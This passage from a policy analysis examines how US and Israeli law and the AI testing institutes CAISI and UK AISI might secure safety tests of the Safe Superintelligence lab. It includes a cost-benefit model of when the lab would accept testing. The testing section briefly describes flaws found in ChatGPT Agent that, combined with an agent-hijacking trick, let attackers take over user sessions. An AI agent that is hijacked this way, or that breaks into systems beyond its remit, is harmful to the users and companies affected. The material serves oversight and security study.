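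The rule also restricts what foreign data centres do with American-controlled chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That unit multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the earlier example do 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, each one scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and the threshold is

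12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

SSI is not based in any of those countries, so this restriction doesn't apply to it. Israel's position is less certain. The older chip rules exempted Israel as a member of a group of partner countries. Singapore was in the same group, and BIS had to add it by name, which suggests that Israel's exemption survived. But Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, so the United States does not treat Israel as one of its closest partners in every respect.

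The rule can affect chips long after they are exported. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre with chips already installed may need new permission if it starts serving a restricted customer. BIS has not proposed a similar rule for labs that refuse safety tests, but it could in principle require foreign data centres to get permission before serving them.

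BIS's authority to control computing services is also open to dispute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it backed a bill to widen its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS also shared the decision with the Treasury and the National Security Council, which it credited with directing and writing the rule (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this credit as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A plan to use chips as leverage for CAISI would have to win over the same departments.

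### What Israel could demand or forbid

Israel's main export statute, the Defense Export Control Law of 2007, requires a licence to export defence equipment, know-how or services. An agency in the defence ministry enforces it. Israel also controls dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. It bases its control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group that it has not joined. The defence ministry generally licenses dual-use exports for military or security use, and the economy ministry licenses civilian ones.

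A general-purpose model does not obviously appear on these lists. A model that could break into computer networks would be more likely to be covered, because the lists include some intrusion software and Israel tightened its oversight of cyber exports in 2021 after scandals over spyware. If it were covered, the ministry could ask for technical details before granting a licence, and so learn something about the model. The ministry could block the export, but it would have no clear right to run the model.

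Israel's encryption controls add little to its authority over SSI. A 1974 order required a defence ministry licence to develop, export or otherwise work with encryption. Israel has since exempted many ordinary products, and it is unclear how much of the order still matters in late 2026. Model weights are not an encryption product, even if SSI stores them on an encrypted disk.

Israel's government could try to use emergency powers to make SSI's Tel Aviv office hand over a model or keep it in the country. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948, which parliament has repeatedly extended. While it lasts, the government can issue regulations that override ordinary laws for up to three months, or longer if parliament agrees. A regulation would have to be no broader than the emergency required, and judges could review it. There is no public sign that ministers have considered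 using one for this purpose.

The army can also call up any reservists among SSI's Israeli staff. That could interrupt the office's work, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to inspect the company's files.

Israel's AI policy is much less intrusive. In 2023 the government chose to leave AI mostly to sector regulators and to favour voluntary standards over a general law. It later created a national AI directorate, mainly to coordinate policy and build up the industry. Israel has no known counterpart of CAISI or UK AISI and was not a founding member of the international network of institutes. The National Cyber Directorate gives advice on AI security, and the military has many people who could run a hacking test. A lab worried about its secrets might well prefer CAISI to the directorate or the military.

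### The US–Israel agreements of 2025 and 2026

The United States and Israel signed a memorandum on AI and energy in July 2025. In January 2026 they issued a joint statement on a strategic partnership in AI and other critical technologies. Israel has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that works on secure supply chains for chips and AI.

These arrangements cover research, investment and infrastructure. Neither bilateral text is known to let one country's officials test a model in the other, or to require a private lab to do anything. The arrangements could still help CAISI, because they give American officials a contact in Jerusalem. Israel also wants American chips and investment, so it would have a reason not to block a reasonable request.

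### CAISI asks for a checkpoint in Tel Aviv

SSI could keep its newest checkpoint only on a server in Tel Aviv that engineers in Palo Alto can log in to. If CAISI asked to test the checkpoint, SSI could refuse, as it could if the server were in Palo Alto.

The government then turns to a body with legal powers, such as the FTC, or uses the Defense Production Act. American courts can generally make a company produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it keeps them abroad. A parent usually controls the files of a subsidiary it wholly owns. SSI might therefore have to list its checkpoints, hand over test logs from Tel Aviv and send executives to testify.

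The government might not obtain the checkpoint itself through the order, because neither power clearly covers weights or a new test, even when everything is in California. SSI's Tel Aviv office gives it one more argument, but a lab with a single office in Palo Alto could make the same main argument.

If a court did order SSI to produce the checkpoint, the company could obey quickly. A checkpoint with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the transfer takes

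(200 × 10⁹ × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

Israel could forbid the transfer if the defence ministry decided that the checkpoint needed an export licence. CAISI is a civilian body, but it would be testing for national security, so the ministry could plausibly treat the export as being for security use. Employees who sent the checkpoint without a licence might then commit an offence in Israel, while the parent company might face penalties in the United States if they didn't send it.

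The Supreme Court noted in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987) that an American court can order disclosure even when foreign law forbids it. But in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Court would not let a lower court dismiss a company's case for failing to produce records that Swiss law protected, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. SSI would probably have to apply for an Israeli licence and show that it had made a real effort to comply. If it had moved the checkpoint to Tel Aviv after the order arrived, a judge would be much less lenient, and prosecutors might call the move obstruction.

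Israel would also have to act before anyone downloaded the checkpoint. It can't effectively ban the transfer of a checkpoint it doesn't know about, and an engineer in Palo Alto could download it in half an hour. Afterwards Israel could punish the people within its reach, but it couldn't get the file back.

The simplest solution is for SSI to keep the weights in Tel Aviv while CAISI tests what the model can do by sending prompts from the United States. Israel might still argue that answers explaining how to attack a network contain controlled know-how, but it would probably approve remote testing more readily than an export of the weights. SSI would have to agree to the test, or an American court would have to accept that some existing power covered it.

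The United States and Israel have a treaty on legal assistance in criminal matters, signed in 1998. Under it, American prosecutors can ask Israel to question witnesses, collect records or search an office, and Israeli police and courts carry out the requests. This could give prosecutors access to a server that SSI's American managers were unable or unwilling to open.

However, the request must be tied to a criminal investigation, so CAISI's wish to examine a model would not be enough. If one of SSI's AI agents had broken into another company, prosecutors could ask for the agent's logs and perhaps for a copy of the checkpoint as evidence. Israel could refuse on grounds such as its own security. Such requests often take months, so a lab could finish the 145-day training run from the earlier example before anyone searched the server. Even a successful request would not require SSI's engineers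 to set up a test, and the treaty could limit what prosecutors shared with CAISI.

### Would moving abroad free SSI?

SSI could make an Israeli company its parent, close the Palo Alto office and move everyone to Tel Aviv. The FTC and Congress would then find it much harder to demand the company's records. They could still question former employees and investors in the United States. Nvidia would be a good investor to question first, since it invested after getting what SiliconANGLE calls "rare access" to SSI's secret research.

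Moving the lab to Israel would itself be an export of all SSI's knowledge. If BIS officials heard about the plan in time, they could impose a licence requirement before the move was complete. They would have less control over what researchers remembered, particularly if those researchers moved to Israel and started again.

SSI would also move from US to Israeli jurisdiction, with its staff, servers and directors all under Israeli law, including the emergency powers. Israel has no institute to run the tests, but it could create one or ask CAISI for help, and the United States could press it to do so.

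American funding gives the US government limited direct power over SSI. The lab already has most of the money it has raised, and US rules on investment abroad target China and other adversaries, so they wouldn't stop an American fund from backing an Israeli lab. The government would have leverage when SSI next raises money. Globes names two Israeli investors, OurCrowd and VentureIsrael, alongside Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia, but most of the reported money came from Nvidia. An investor that depends on export licences for its own business might be reluctant to back a lab in open conflict with the administration.

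SSI's staff are another reason for it to stay in the United States. Most seem to work in California, and some would rather join a rival than move. SSI's first chief executive, Daniel Gross, has already left for Meta.

Chips are probably the strongest form of leverage. SiliconANGLE reports that the July deal with Nvidia will increase SSI's computing power roughly tenfold. The machines' location is not public. If they are in the United States, SSI can't leave American jurisdiction completely while it trains on them. If SSI wanted them in Israel, BIS could end Israel's exemption and require a licence. Even an informal request to Nvidia to delay a delivery could hurt SSI, whatever its legal basis.

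This leverage depends on how SSI builds its models. JNS reports that Sutskever has told associates he has found a "different mountain to climb" from the one he worked on at OpenAI. If the new method needed as little compute as the efficient run in the earlier example, SSI might already own enough chips to train a powerful model. But in July he told Bloomberg that SSI's research was worth scaling up and that "a big Nvidia computer" would make this possible, so for now he seems to need the chips.

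## What can a testing institute offer a lab that sells nothing?

A testing institute could probably help a lab like SSI most by helping it keep its secrets. It could also run tests that need classified knowledge, which the lab can't run alone. UK AISI has given other researchers grants and computing time, but the sums are tiny for a company that has raised billions of dollars. SSI would also have to trust the testers with its research, and changes at CAISI during 2026 have made that harder.

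### Why the usual rewards fail

A company with a launch date has an interest in who tests its models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that OpenAI called in June 2026 for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Analysts in the article warned that security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. Working with a civilian institute that already knows the company makes such a delay less likely.

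SSI has no confirmed launch that anyone could delay. It has no customers to reassure with a good test result, and it isn't seeking a government contract that such a result could help it win.

Peer pressure is also weaker on a lab that sells nothing. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out of the June order's voluntary framework to face informal pressure or damage to their reputations as competitors join. That could worry a company whose customers compare suppliers, but SSI's reputation matters mostly to investors and researchers, who have backed or joined it without any public test.

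The usual rewards would start to work if SSI prepared a product. Until then, an institute has to offer something a research company would find useful.

### Nvidia's look at SSI's research

SSI has let at least one outside company see some of its work. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research" (Nvidia, 2026). SSI would also get Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computers, which would increase its computing power about tenfold. SSI expected this to take 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), so the increase may still be under way.

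Neither company disclosed the size of the investment. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports, which Verdict traces to Bloomberg and Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) traces to Reuters.

It would be wrong to call $5 billion the price of access, because Nvidia presumably received shares for its money. If the deal valued SSI at $32 billion before the investment, Nvidia's share would be

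5 ÷ (32 + 5) ≈ 13.5%

The actual terms are not public, but SSI's net reward for showing its research was much less than $5 billion. The reward may have been mainly that SSI got a large investment and scarce chips sooner than it otherwise could have.

Nvidia also had advantages that a government tester lacks. It was already an investor in SSI in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, so the two companies knew each other. Its stake would lose value if SSI's research leaked. It also had a commercial motive, because the deal helped it compete with Google. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, as The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports.

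Nobody has said what Nvidia saw. It may have watched a presentation or read some results without ever using a model, and it had no known reason to look for dangerous abilities. The deal is good evidence that SSI will show an outsider some of its work in return for something it badly wants, but weak evidence that it would let officials spend two weeks trying to make its model hack a network.

SSI's earlier use of Google's chips may be just as informative. Google, a competitor of SSI, rents out most of these chips through its data centres. If SSI rented them this way, it was already running secret work on a rival's machines, presumably under technical and contractual protections it found acceptable. A testing institute could ask what those protections were and offer at least the same.

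### What the institutes have supplied so far

Help against espionage would suit SSI well, but there is little public record of either institute giving it to labs. The nearest example concerns a product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. SSI would instead need friendly experts to try to steal its weights, and there is no public record of either institute doing this for a lab.

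Other agencies, particularly the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, have more of the necessary expertise. The Justice Department's new task force might also help, though prosecutors usually act only after a theft. CAISI could use the TRAINS Taskforce to ask NSA specialists to check SSI's defences.

A government could also tell SSI which foreign groups were trying to break in and how. Neither institute has publicly reported giving a developer classified information of this kind. Sharing it with SSI would be awkward because the United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, and Sutskever may not be one. A cleared security manager might receive a briefing and be unable to share it with him. Unclassified warnings, such as a list of internet addresses to block, would avoid this problem.

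The June order's clearinghouse for software flaws is another possible source of warnings. Ropes & Gray thinks it could provide valuable intelligence but warns that a court might later order participants to hand over what they shared.

Tests that need secret knowledge are easier to offer because governments have already run them. American law treats much information about nuclear weapons design as secret even if a private person works it out, so a lab can't safely write the answers needed to grade such a test itself. Anthropic has worked on nuclear tests since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's warheads. In 2025 the two announced a filter that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early trials.

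That help did not come from CAISI. But CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the biological abilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, apparently without charging for it. SSI, with about 50 AI researchers, is unlikely to employ virologists or weapons designers, so free access to them would be valuable if it wanted to know what its model could do. It has more reason than most companies to find out, because it says it wants to build a safe system.

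Computing time would appeal to SSI only in very large amounts. UK AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI computers for its own work, but no frontier lab is publicly known to have received that time through the institute. The largest of these machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. Its chips are about as fast as those in the earlier compute example. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, the whole machine would reach 10²⁶ operations after

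10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 531 days.

At $3 per chip-hour, a year's use of every chip in Britain's machine would be worth about $143 million, or about 3% of Nvidia's reported investment. Britain could not give one American company the whole machine without turning away the university researchers it was built for. SSI might also refuse to put secret work on a shared public computer. CAISI has no comparable machine to lend.

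The British institute's research grants are generous by academic standards. Its Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, started in July 2025 with £15 million. Each project could receive up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business contributed up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $35 million), with around 60 projects selected in eight countries. An earlier programme, on how AI affects society, had £8.5 million.

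The Amazon credits together would rent 20,000 chips for about four and a half days. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the Alignment Project's backers, so a rich lab is more likely to fund it than to apply for a grant. CAISI has no known grant programme on this scale.

Legal protection would have to come from Congress or another agency. Neither institute can promise a lab that it won't be prosecuted or sued, and the June order directs the Justice Department to prioritize cases of people using AI to break into computers illegally. A lab that had lost control of an agent might therefore hesitate to show officials its records.

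The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and software flaws, and limits the government's use of that information to regulate them. If SSI's model found a flaw in a bank's software, a report of the flaw might qualify, but a record of the model's own dangerous behaviour probably would not. Congress has been renewing the law for short periods since it lapsed in 2025, so SSI would first need to check that it was in force.

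The June order also promises to protect developers' confidentiality and intellectual property, and to guard against "insider risk", the danger that someone with permission to see a secret misuses it. Ropes & Gray advises companies to examine these terms before joining because the order left the details open. SSI would benefit more from firm limits on who can see its material than from a general promise of goodwill.

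A testing institute could still offer such a lab credibility. In 2024 the US and UK institutes published joint test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which gave the developers independent evidence to cite. But investors valued SSI at $32 billion without such evidence, and Nvidia preferred to make its own assessment.

A confidential report might still help a lab with smaller investors who can't judge the research, or with job applicants who worry about safety. Its claims would have to be modest because, as Singh points out, testing can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious safety problem remains. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so at present only UK AISI could offer public recognition.

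### When would SSI say yes?

A lab that considered only its own costs and benefits would accept a test if

B > C + p × L

where B is the value of what the lab receives, C the cost of its staff's time, p the added chance that the test causes a leak, and L the value the lab would lose in a leak.

As an illustration, suppose five SSI employees spend two weeks on a test and each costs $2 million a year. Their time costs about $0.4 million. Suppose the test also adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak that would destroy the company's whole $32 billion value. The expected loss is

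0.001 × $32 billion = $32 million

so SSI would need benefits worth more than $32.4 million. The staff cost hardly matters. The entire £27 million Alignment Project would barely cover one such test, and CAISI's annual budget would cover less than a third of it.

The figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the chance of a leak:

| Illustrative test | Staff cost | Added chance of a leak | Loss if it happens | Benefit SSI would need |
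|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials send prompts; the model stays on SSI's computers | $0.4 million | 0.001% | $32 billion | $0.7 million |
| Escorted visitors also read code and records | $0.4 million | 0.1% | $32 billion | $32.4 million |
| The same visit, but a leak costs SSI a quarter of its value | $0.4 million | 0.1% | $8 billion | $8.4 million |
| SSI gives the government a copy of the weights | $0.4 million | 1% | $32 billion | $320.4 million |

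Most leaks would probably cost SSI less than its full $32 billion valuation, because it would still have its staff, chips and cash if a rival learned one of its methods. But the valuation predates Nvidia's investment, and SSI may think its research is worth far more. Repeated tests also raise the risk. Ten visits with a 0.1 per cent risk each carry a combined risk of almost 1 per cent, or an expected loss of about $319 million at the full valuation.

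An institute can offer a lab much more by lowering the chance of a leak (p) than by raising the benefit of testing (B). Using prompts alone instead of an escorted visit cuts SSI's expected losses by almost $32 million, though the institute learns less. With a £1 million grant, worth about $1.3 million, SSI would break even only if the chance of a leak was below about 1 in 35,000. The institute might achieve that with a remote test, but probably not with a team reading SSI's code.

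Help against espionage works differently, because its value grows with the value of the secret. If the institute's advice lowers the chance of theft by d, the condition becomes

B + d × L > C + p × L.

Suppose SSI's secret is worth $32 billion, and a security check lowers the chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points while the visit adds 0.1. The check reduces SSI's expected loss by $64 million and the visit adds $32 million, so SSI comes out ahead even without a grant or computing time. If the secret were worth ten times as much, the net gain would be ten times larger. Security help is therefore a more promising offer than money, though the institute would have to show that its visits removed more risk than they created.

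Compensation for a leak would also help in theory, but US agencies generally can't promise open-ended payments without authority from Congress. A promise of $32 billion from a centre as small as CAISI would not be believable anyway.

The formula leaves out some of SSI's possible motives. SSI's founders may want to know whether their model is dangerous even if the answer has no market value, or they may refuse any visit on principle. If SSI expected that refusing would lead to a compulsory order for its records, avoiding that order would also count as a benefit.

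### CAISI's independence

SSI would have to estimate the chance of a leak without knowing exactly who would see CAISI's findings. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), two former officials said anonymously that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. This request makes the estimate harder. Critics feared the White House could alter the centre's findings or mute them to please the technology industry.

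The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks. It also promised continued American leadership.

The change seems to have begun months earlier. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official in the report CNA carried. A White House official said the later plan to move three of the centre's leaders was a response to poor coordination with Commerce. That is a reasonable administrative motive, but it leaves open who can read a company's test results.

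People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that in June, Cairncross and others instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while officials carried out Trump's new order. The White House also had CAISI remove its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

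A lab as secretive as SSI might welcome a tester that publishes nothing, since unpublished results can't embarrass it in public. But when CAISI reports informally to the White House, the results may reach people who never signed a confidentiality agreement. SSI's lawyers would want a written list of recipients, including any in the White House, and a rule that CAISI must tell the company before adding anyone.

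Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also improve what CAISI can offer, because the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force and could arrange threat warnings or a security check more easily than a small office in Commerce could. SSI would have to decide whether that help was worth the political exposure, and Anthropic's treatment in 2026 is a good reason for caution.

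UK AISI is further from those disputes and still publishes results. It has more money for research, but it would need American cooperation to provide some of the security help SSI might want.

### Would a tester who needs goodwill test weakly?

An institute that has to persuade a lab to let it in may avoid upsetting the lab. It could choose easy tasks, stop after a few attempts or describe a bad result gently so that the lab invites it back. The Associated Press notes that large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The risk is greater if the institute has promised the lab rewards, because its staff will want the partnership to look successful.

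This objection is strong. Even METR has admitted to some influence of this kind, but it criticised Anthropic's risk report in public. So a tester that depends on a company's consent can still criticise it, though outsiders can't tell how much criticism METR held back.

Public funding gives CAISI and UK AISI some protection from pressure by the companies they test, because they don't need those companies' fees. If they lost SSI, they would lose access but no income. But CAISI's political superiors may also want a particular answer. Hindustan Times reported that White House advisers, including David Sacks, had warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

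A bad test result could delay a launch at OpenAI and lose it sales. SSI has no product, so it lacks this common reason to want a weak test. It would still want a narrow one, so that visitors learn as little as possible about its methods. The institute should therefore worry less about pressure to soften a score and more about which checkpoints, records and tools SSI keeps out of view.

The institute can reduce both risks by setting the terms before it sees any results. The agreement could state the tasks, the number of attempts, the computing power for each attempt and the rule for choosing checkpoints. SSI would receive the security help in return for that access, whatever the score. If SSI withheld something, the institute could record the gap in its confidential report, even if it couldn't tell the public.

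The people who provide the rewards should also be separate from those who run the tests. NSA specialists could check SSI's defences while CAISI's evaluators tested the model, so that nobody had to criticise a company they were also responsible for keeping satisfied. CAISI could run the same tasks on a public model with known scores and show reviewers the results. If the public model scored much lower than usual, the reviewers would know the test was too weak, without seeing anything from SSI.

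These measures can't stop SSI from ending the arrangement after an unwelcome result. The institute would still have learned something from the first test, and one test with full access may be worth more than a series of friendly visits. The institute should set its minimum terms before negotiations start and be prepared to leave without a deal.
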